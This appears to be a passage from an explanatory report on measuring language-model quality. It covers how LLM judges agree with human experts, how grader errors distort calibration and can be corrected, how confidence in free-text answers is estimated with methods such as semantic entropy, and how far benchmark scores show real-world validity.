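An LLM judge receives the question, the answer and instructions, usually with a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). It returns a verdict, often with an explanation. It can accept "before October" for "by 30 September". If the reference says that a topographic map shows "relief", the judge can use its own knowledge to accept "rivers" as well. But it can also follow that knowledge when it contradicts the reference.

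Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the new reference. Half the answers to be graded matched the new reference and half matched the old one, so a judge that passed everything would score 50% and one that graded by the facts instead would score 0%. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 97.6% to 95.3% for GPT-5. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given itself.

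False references are rare in a good benchmark, and the judges did very well with the original ones. The finding matters most when the judge needs the reference, for instance because a fact has changed since its training. Newer models may not all be as steady as GPT-5. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's performance dropped more than the other tested models' did when a text contradicted what the model had learned in training. The paper suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, although that is an inference from a different task.

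Rubric judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three LLM judges and Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, grade 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. Wherever the criteria had ordered levels, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labelers. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Jev made one of its most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

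A majority vote among such judges therefore offers little protection. Some of these "errors" may be differences in convention, since the human raters had instructions that the judges did not have. However, in four of the six datasets with several raters per item, the judges matched the human labels at least as well as a single rater matched the other raters.

### Agreement beyond chance

Testers usually validate a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. The count can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

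$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a doctor each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%. By chance, both would pass $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ and both would reject $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so $p_e = 0.82$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.17$$

The judge and the doctor each reject 10 out of 100 answers, but only 2.5 of those are the same answers, so the judge misses three quarters of what the doctor rejects.

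In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated both percentage agreement and kappa for 21 judges that chose the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by human experts, the judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If "first", "second" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be 1/3 and an agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.77. Their agreement figures leave out the pairs that the experts called ties, while their kappas probably include them, which would account for much of the gap. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the average gap was only 10 points.

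Other results in the paper don't depend on this. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on JudgeBench, so a strong judge can be very good at recognizing correct answers. Consistency was a poor guide to quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers ran it again, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a judge that ignores order. A preference for longer answers, which was a problem with earlier judges, was negligible in all 21, at least with the one set of instructions the researchers used.

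### Judges compared with physicians

LLM judges are usually checked against human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took questions from flashcards that German medical students use and had five models answer them. Physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers, using the flashcard's answer as a guide. All ten physicians graded the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.61.

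The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the majority of the ten physicians, while the average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. On this material, the judge agreed with the panel about as well as the average physician did. The next best judge reached 0.616 and the worst 0.327.

The physicians' figures also show a weakness of kappa. The physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 83% of those from a larger model in the same family, yet kappa was lower for Gemma 3 4B (0.62 against 0.66). Gemma 3 4B was wrong so often that the physicians would have agreed on most of its answers by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. This makes kappas hard to compare between tests with different shares of right answers. It is better to report how often a judge passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones.

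Even good agreement can hide a bias toward particular models. Four of the five models that also served as judges passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did, which is enough to change a ranking. The judges also rarely abstained. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash gave a verdict on every answer.

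Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and the judge accepted 270, so measured accuracy was 30% with the experts' grades and 36% with the judge's. Together with the kappa, these totals imply that the judge passed 187 of the 220 answers that the experts accepted and 83 of the 523 that they rejected. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements and found, among other things, answers with errors in unnecessary content and answers that used nonexistent medical terms.

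Judges seem less reliable when the task is to interpret what someone meant. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had people rate 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks by teachers and their interviewers. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between models but often diverged from the human ratings on individual remarks, especially when the meaning was not literal. The researchers recommend using such judges to screen out weak models, but not to replace human raters.

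### What "right" means when experts disagree

Philipp and colleagues counted an answer as correct if most of the physicians who gave a verdict accepted it. At first, only two physicians graded the answers to most questions, and 2,770 of 18,000 answers had no majority. A tenth physician then graded these and settled 2,537, so in many cases an answer counted as correct because this one person accepted it. The researchers excluded the 2% of answers that still had no majority.

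Whether a model is calibrated depends on what the label "right" means. Suppose a model gives 0.7 confidence to each of 100 answers, and seven of ten physicians accept each one. If "right" means that most physicians accept the answer, all 100 are right and the model is underconfident by 0.3. But if it means that a randomly chosen physician would accept the answer, the model is perfectly calibrated.

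The majority verdict is the better standard when the question has a factual answer, such as the last day for canceling a contract, because then the dissenters are mistaken. When experts weigh risks or read the question differently, the share who accept the answer is more informative, and a majority label discards it. Testers can keep both by publishing the individual verdicts. The rest of this section assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and covers the effects of grading errors.

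### How grader errors distort calibration

A grader's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the grader passes

$$p_{\text{observed}} = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

A grader that passes 75% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. If 80% of the answers are right, this grader passes $0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.62$ of them. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.80 would be perfectly calibrated, but the test would make it appear overconfident by 0.18.

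If the grader's error rates are the same at every confidence level, the same equation applies to each level. A calibrated model with confidence $c$ then has an observed accuracy of $0.10 + 0.65c$, which is 0.72 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.23 at 0.20. The model looks overconfident at confidence levels above 0.29 and slightly underconfident below that.

A larger test set makes the biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that averaging several graders' labels or taking their majority vote does not generally remove it either. In the paper's experiments, adjusting a model's confidence to match uncorrected labels could make its true calibration worse.

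Grading errors also lower the measured AUROC. If 80% of the answers are correct, about 97% of those this grader passes are right, but only 47% of those it fails are wrong. A confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured at 0.63.

### Correcting for the grader

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

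In the example, this is $(0.62 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.75 + 0.90 - 1) = 0.52/0.65 = 0.80$. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

To correct for an AI judge's errors, a tester needs a sample of answers that both the judge and human experts have graded. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the paper used these figures to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs.

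Hanada and Futami extend the correction to ECE. They replace each verdict with a corrected value. In the example, a pass counts as $0.90/0.65 = 1.38$ and a fail as $-0.10/0.65 = -0.15$. These values make no sense for a single answer, but their average in each confidence group is an unbiased estimate of the group's true accuracy.

The correction also adds uncertainty, since the sensitivity and specificity are estimates. If experts grade 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate these rates, the corrected accuracy in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 0.11, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. If the experts instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and the tester ignored the judge, the margin would be about 0.06. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.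 On an easier benchmark, a judge could be accurate enough to be worth using.

### When the correction fails

If a judge is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a denominator of 0.38 when Mistral Large judged Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions, but 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3 12B's. A tester who measures the judge's error rates on one model and applies them to another can therefore get a badly wrong comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected result favored the worse model with high confidence.

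Too few labels can also produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one movie catalog from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. No correction can recover defects from a judge that never reports any, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge found none in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23.

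For calibration, the most serious grading failure is an error rate that varies with the model's confidence, or with something related to confidence, such as answer length. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 400 short answers with a confidence of 0.90 and 500 long answers with a confidence of 0.72, so that 360 answers in each group are right. The grader passes 90% of the right short answers but only 60% of the right long ones, and it passes 10% of the wrong answers in each group. Its overall sensitivity is 0.75, as before.

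| Answers | Confidence | True accuracy | Observed | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 short | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 500 long | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| All 900 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The corrected overall accuracy is exactly right, which could reassure a tester who checks only that. But the corrected accuracy of the short answers is above 1, and the long answers look badly overconfident. The true ECE is 0, but the measured ECE is 0.18 both before and after the correction.

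Errors of this kind can also make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose only 70% of the answers a model gives with 0.90 confidence are right. The judge passes all of these, but it also passes two thirds of the wrong answers because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model. The measured accuracy is then 90%, which matches the stated confidence. The self-preference that Philipp and colleagues found makes this a real risk when the judge and the graded model come from the same family.

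Hanada and Futami estimate error rates without true labels by using how often several graders agree. This works only if the graders' mistakes are independent once the true label is known, and the shared errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found suggest that LLM judges often fail to meet this condition. The safer method is to have experts grade a sample at each confidence level and estimate the error rates for each level separately. In the example, using a sensitivity of 0.90 for short answers and 0.60 for long ones recovers the true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.72. With ten confidence levels instead of two, the tester would need about five times as many expert grades for the same precision at each level.

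## How confident a model is in an open-ended answer

A calibration test needs a confidence for each answer as well as a grade. To get a confidence for free text, testers commonly read off the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. The 90% on the bookkeeper's screen could have come from any of these methods, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer.

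### Sequence probability and stated confidence

The words and pieces of words that a language model writes are called tokens. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its $N$ token probabilities:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(s_i \mid s_{<i},\, x)$$

This product is a natural measure of confidence when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, but in free text it is only the probability of one wording. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 60% to the correct answer, "by 30 September", divided evenly among twelve wordings, and 10% to the wrong answer, "31 October", which it always words the same way. Each correct wording has a probability of only 5%, so the wrong answer looks twice as likely as any of them.

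Sequence probability also falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.59 for a 5-token answer and 0.12 for a 20-token one. Testers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar note in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide low confidence in an important part of the answer. If the date in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.30 and every other token has 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

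Many commercial developers do not release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how confident it is. The number it states is also generated text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This method needs token probabilities, but it does not depend on how many ways the answer can be worded.

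### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, one of the error detectors that Janiak and colleagues later tested. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on more models and kinds of questions in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The method has three steps.

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times (ten in most of Farquhar's tests). It picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers can differ.
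2. **Group by meaning.** An entailment model or an LLM compares the answers, and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. It reads them together with the question, because "30 September" alone does not entail anything about a contract.
3. **Take the entropy of the groups.** If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

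A tester who can see the token probabilities may instead compute $p_c$ by adding the probabilities of the answers in the group. In Farquhar's experiments, counting the answers worked about as well.

Suppose the chatbot answers the bookkeeper's question ten times and words every answer differently. An entropy over strings treats them as ten separate outcomes with a share of 1/10 each, which gives $\ln 10 = 2.30$, the highest possible value for ten samples. It would be 2.30 even if all ten answers meant the same thing. Grouping them by meaning gives a different result:

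| Meaning | Answers | Share | $-p \ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 31 October | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 30 June | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If all ten answers meant 30 September, the semantic entropy would be 0.

Farquhar and colleagues compared methods for detecting wrong answers on five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Semantic entropy was clearly better, although the models tested are now several generations old.

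Semantic entropy is not a confidence in the sense that calibration requires. The bookkeeper can't tell from a value of 0.90 how often such answers are right unless someone has matched entropies to accuracies on a graded sample. Semantic entropy also describes the question rather than the answer she sees, so it is 0.90 whether the chatbot shows her the single "30 June" answer or "30 September". The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer is specific to that answer (0.1 for June and 0.6 for September) and has the form of a probability, though it may not match how often such answers are right.

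Both measures depend on the grouping. In one case, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". Farquhar's method put these answers in separate groups, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, and wrongly flagged them as unreliable. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the similar case of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

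### Repeated errors

A model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time. All ten answers then fall into one group, and the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and they say it does not help with errors a model has learned from its training data.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects repeated errors by four open models on trivia and science questions. An error counted as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost from the definition, because an error with an entropy of 0 can at best tie with a right answer.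 P(True) did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.75.

Bigger models do not seem to solve the problem. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors on the science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As models improve, semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of their errors.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B had made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect errors from the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. Adding activations from a second model that read the answer raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93. This method requires graded answers for training and access to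 model internals. It would also help less if both models made the same error, as LLM judges often do when they grade with rubrics.

### Questions with many right answers

A model asked ten times to name one element that a topographic map shows might answer "rivers", "roads", "relief" and seven other things. All ten answers are right, but their semantic entropy is 2.30, the same as if a chatbot asked about a deadline had made up ten different ones.

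*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 questions, each in several matched versions. One version has a single right answer, while another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The study compared 16 confidence methods on five models. Its main measure is how well a method picks out the answers to discard, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

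All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers. The score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262, moving it from second best to worst. The spread of answers across samples can't directly explain the drop for stated confidence, because the model states its confidence in one particular answer.

Another version of each question left out a detail needed to answer it. Here the methods tended to make the opposite error and underestimate uncertainty. For example, a chatbot that is asked "When can we cancel?" might assume a standard contract and give the same date ten times, when it should have asked which contract the user meant.

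Testers can avoid mistaking variety for doubt by asking about one answer at a time. The question "Does a topographic map show rivers?" has a single right answer, so disagreement among samples would be a real warning sign. This method would still miss an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Sem-ECE and its two estimators

The share of samples that agree on an answer lies between 0 and 1, so a tester can compare it with accuracy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues used this idea to build a calibration test called Sem-ECE (*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, 2026). They sampled 50 answers to each question, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and graded them against a reference answer. They then calculated ECE, treating the most frequent meaning as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence.

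They estimated this share in two ways:

$$\hat{c}_1 = \max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k) \qquad\qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z}_N)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_N(k)$ is the share of answers in sample $N$ with meaning $k$, $\hat{z}_N$ is the most frequent meaning in that sample, and $E$ is a separate sample. The estimator $\text{Sem}_1$ finds the most frequent meaning and measures its share on the same answers. $\text{Sem}_2$ finds the most frequent meaning in one half of the answers and measures its share on the other half.

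$\text{Sem}_1$ tends to be too high because an answer often wins partly by luck. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With ten samples, the winner's share averages 0.65. If the tester picks the winner from ten samples and measures its share in ten new ones, the average is 0.55. This is the correct average for the chosen answers, and it is below 0.60 because the 40% answer is sometimes chosen.

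With more samples, both estimates approach the true share. In practice, the choice hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions, and $\text{Sem}_2$ gave the lower ECE in all 15 combinations, but never by more than 0.02. These are the results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, $\text{Sem}_1$ | ECE, $\text{Sem}_2$ |
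|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The lower ECE of $\text{Sem}_2$, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage, does not mean that it measures calibration more accurately. Their proofs show that on some moderately hard questions, $\text{Sem}_2$ gives a lower ECE than $\text{Sem}_1$ but is further from the value that unlimited samples would give. The comparison with stated confidence is also slightly unfair, because they counted a missing or unreadable confidence as 100%.

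The size of the errors matters more than the differences between estimators. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the models answered 5% to 21% of questions correctly, and even $\text{Sem}_2$ gave an ECE between 0.44 and 0.67. Strong models also often repeated the same wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer to a question made up 83.5% of its answers on average, but was right only 48% of the time. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than this share was.

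Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) viewed agreement more favorably in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses, many of them more than a thousand tokens long, from up to 20 open models. Only agreement on the final answer was well calibrated. Stated confidence and P(True) clustered near the top of the scale whether or not the answer was right. But all the tasks were multiple choice or arithmetic, so the researchers didn't need an LLM judge to decide what was correct.

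The two studies may disagree because they used different types of question. A model probably won't make the same slip in a long calculation ten times, but it can repeat a false belief about an obscure person that often. For factual questions in free text, the results of Wang and colleagues are the better guide, and they suggest that agreement among a model's answers does not by itself justify much confidence.

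### Long answers with many claims

If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the whole contract, a single confidence figure is of little use. Suppose the summary makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If the model reported 60%, the bookkeeper would doubt the cancellation date, even though that claim is 95% likely to be right. If it reported 95%, she wouldn't see that the summary has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

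Semantic entropy also fails on whole passages, because two long answers rarely entail each other and almost every sample forms its own group. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups for Llama 3.1 8B. When all ten samples are in separate groups, the entropy calculated from group counts is ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the question.

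Farquhar and colleagues scored each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, an LLM wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. Regenerating the whole biography would have worked less well, because one version may discuss a person's family and another her career. The method detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

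Another method needs less computation because it skips the extra questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) generated 25 responses to the same prompt and checked whether each one entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy of the split among these three groups, so a claim scores 0 whether all 25 responses support it, all contradict it or none mentions it. The share of responses that support the claim would separate the first case from the other two, although a low share could still mean that the responses were about other things.

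Scoring claims one by one also can't reveal what is missing. Every sentence in a summary of the contract could be right while the summary leaves out the automatic renewal clause.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Most of the recent evidence on stated confidence comes from tests with fixed answer choices. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts the models could not have known. Each model answered the whole set three times and stated a probability for each answer.

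Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. With a constant confidence of 82.7%, it would have scored 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a constant confidence of 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

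The single human tester, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person's score doesn't show that the best models are as well calibrated as people in general. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest with free-text answers, in which 17 teams of trivia players competed against GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B on questions whose clues became gradually easier. The players were generally better calibrated, and the models were more often confidently wrong on the early clues. But those models are much older than the ones in the 2026 test.

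*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Four of the six question sets were true-or-false or multiple choice, and in a fifth, the models only judged answers supplied by someone else.

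In the sixth set, LifeEval, the answers are numbers. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables, so they needed no grader and could change the difficulty without changing the topic. On average, the models gave a probability of 34.2% for the 1-year range, when the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

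Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. These results may be too favorable, because the main analysis included only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. The researchers also dropped 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", the kind of signal ordinary users see.

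In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in short free-text answers depends on wording. They applied five confidence methods to nine models and 4,000 test questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. To test stated confidence, they kept the answer fixed and asked for the confidence in seven ways, for example as a probability, a score out of 10 or a phrase such as "almost certain". In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Of the five methods, stated confidence was the least robust to changes in the prompt.

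They also checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. On one biology question, GPT-4o stated a confidence of 0.90 for the right answer (the ovary) and 0.95 for a wrong one (the fallopian tube), while P(True) gave 1.00 and 0.00. Across all the models, only P(True) and token probability responded to changes in meaning more than random numbers did. A weakness of this test is that it rewards a change in either direction, even if the wrong answer gets the higher confidence.

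A simulation in the same paper shows why ordinary calibration tests can miss this problem. A method that was given the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its scores could help a user identify questions that were likely to be answered wrongly, but it would give two conflicting answers to the same question the same confidence.

Neither ConfidenceBench nor the study by Michael and colleagues tested free-text answers. Xia and colleagues tested only brief factual ones and left out methods that use repeated samples. None of the three provides evidence about advice, explanations or summaries. The best results on multiple-choice questions are encouraging, but Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place on ConfidenceBench and still had an ECE of 0.20 on SimpleQA and 0.46 on Humanity's Last Exam when Wang and colleagues tested its stated confidence.

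### How training can harm calibration

A model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If it gives the actual next token a probability of $p$, its penalty is $-\ln p$. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Models at this stage are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which showed that calibration got worse after the company trained the model on human preferences.

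In preference training, people compare answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, there is a 70% chance that the deadline is in September and a 30% chance that it is in October. A model that answers in these proportions will be right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, while one that always answers "September" will be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes both the probability of "September" and the agreement among samples toward 100%, although the chance that "September" is right remains 70%.

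Müller and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared models before and after instruction tuning. Many of the tuned models, though not the Mistral models, put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely avoided the problem, but gpt-oss and Magistral did not. The researchers suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they could not test this because the developers do not disclose enough about their methods.

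Michael and colleagues suggest that preference training may also teach models to sound sure, if people prefer answers that do. But the reasoning models' good LifeEval results show that later training does not have to make stated confidence worse.

Scoring rules can add to the problem. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take up, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining even if $p$ is 0.01. If a wrong answer lost $k$ points, a guess would earn $p - k(1-p)$ on average and would beat abstaining only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 3$, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

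This explains why developers who aim for high scores end up with models that rarely abstain. It doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model could guess and still attach a confidence of only 1% to its answer. Benchmarks that count right answers give the same score whatever the stated confidence. To encourage calibration, they would also have to score the confidence, for example with the Brier score.

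### What developers publish

GPT-4's technical report is still a rare exception in including calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine later model families, but they describe their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The review also does not cover system cards that developers have published since.

One proposal is to include a calibration score next to the main score in every benchmark result and leaderboard. Developers would have to state which kind of confidence they measured, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. The score for stated confidence is more relevant to chatbot users, because they normally see only the text.

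## Benchmark scores as stand-ins for real work

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 90% of the questions on a contract benchmark, and the grader makes no mistakes. The bookkeeper still doesn't know how often the chatbot will read her suppliers' contracts correctly. For her, the score is a proxy metric, something people measure because what they care about is hard to measure. Its usefulness depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

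### From a test score to a job

Anyone who goes from "scores 90% on this test" to "does this job well" makes four assumptions.

1. **The test items represent the job.** Take the earlier benchmark with nine English contracts for every German one, and suppose the chatbot gets 95% of the English ones right but only 45% of the German ones. Its score is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 45 = 90\%$. At a firm where 80% of the contracts are German, it would be right only $0.2 \times 95 + 0.8 \times 45 = 55\%$ of the time.
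2. **The grader applies the job's standard.** A benchmark may accept "30 September" as a complete answer. If the contract also requires written notice, an answer that leaves this out passes the test but could cost the firm a year of fees.
3. **The model did not see the answers in training.** Researchers call this fault contamination. If a model has memorized a share $m$ of the answers and gets a share $a$ of the other questions right, its score is $m + (1-m)a$. With half the answers memorized, a score of 90% means that it gets only 80% of new questions right.
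4. **Nobody optimized the model for the test.** Optimization can inflate a score even if the model never sees an answer. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each right 70% of the time, tests each on 200 questions and releases the one that scores best. Chance typically moves each score by about 3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 76% on average. Real versions share many errors, which shrinks the effect, but a developer may also test far more than 20.

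### Kinds of validity

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Researchers now look for several kinds of evidence that a benchmark has construct validity.

A test has content validity when its items cover all the important parts of what it should measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers.

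A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance in the real setting. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) considers a user who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its score on a reasoning test. The user would first have to check that models with higher reasoning scores are better at filling in tax forms.

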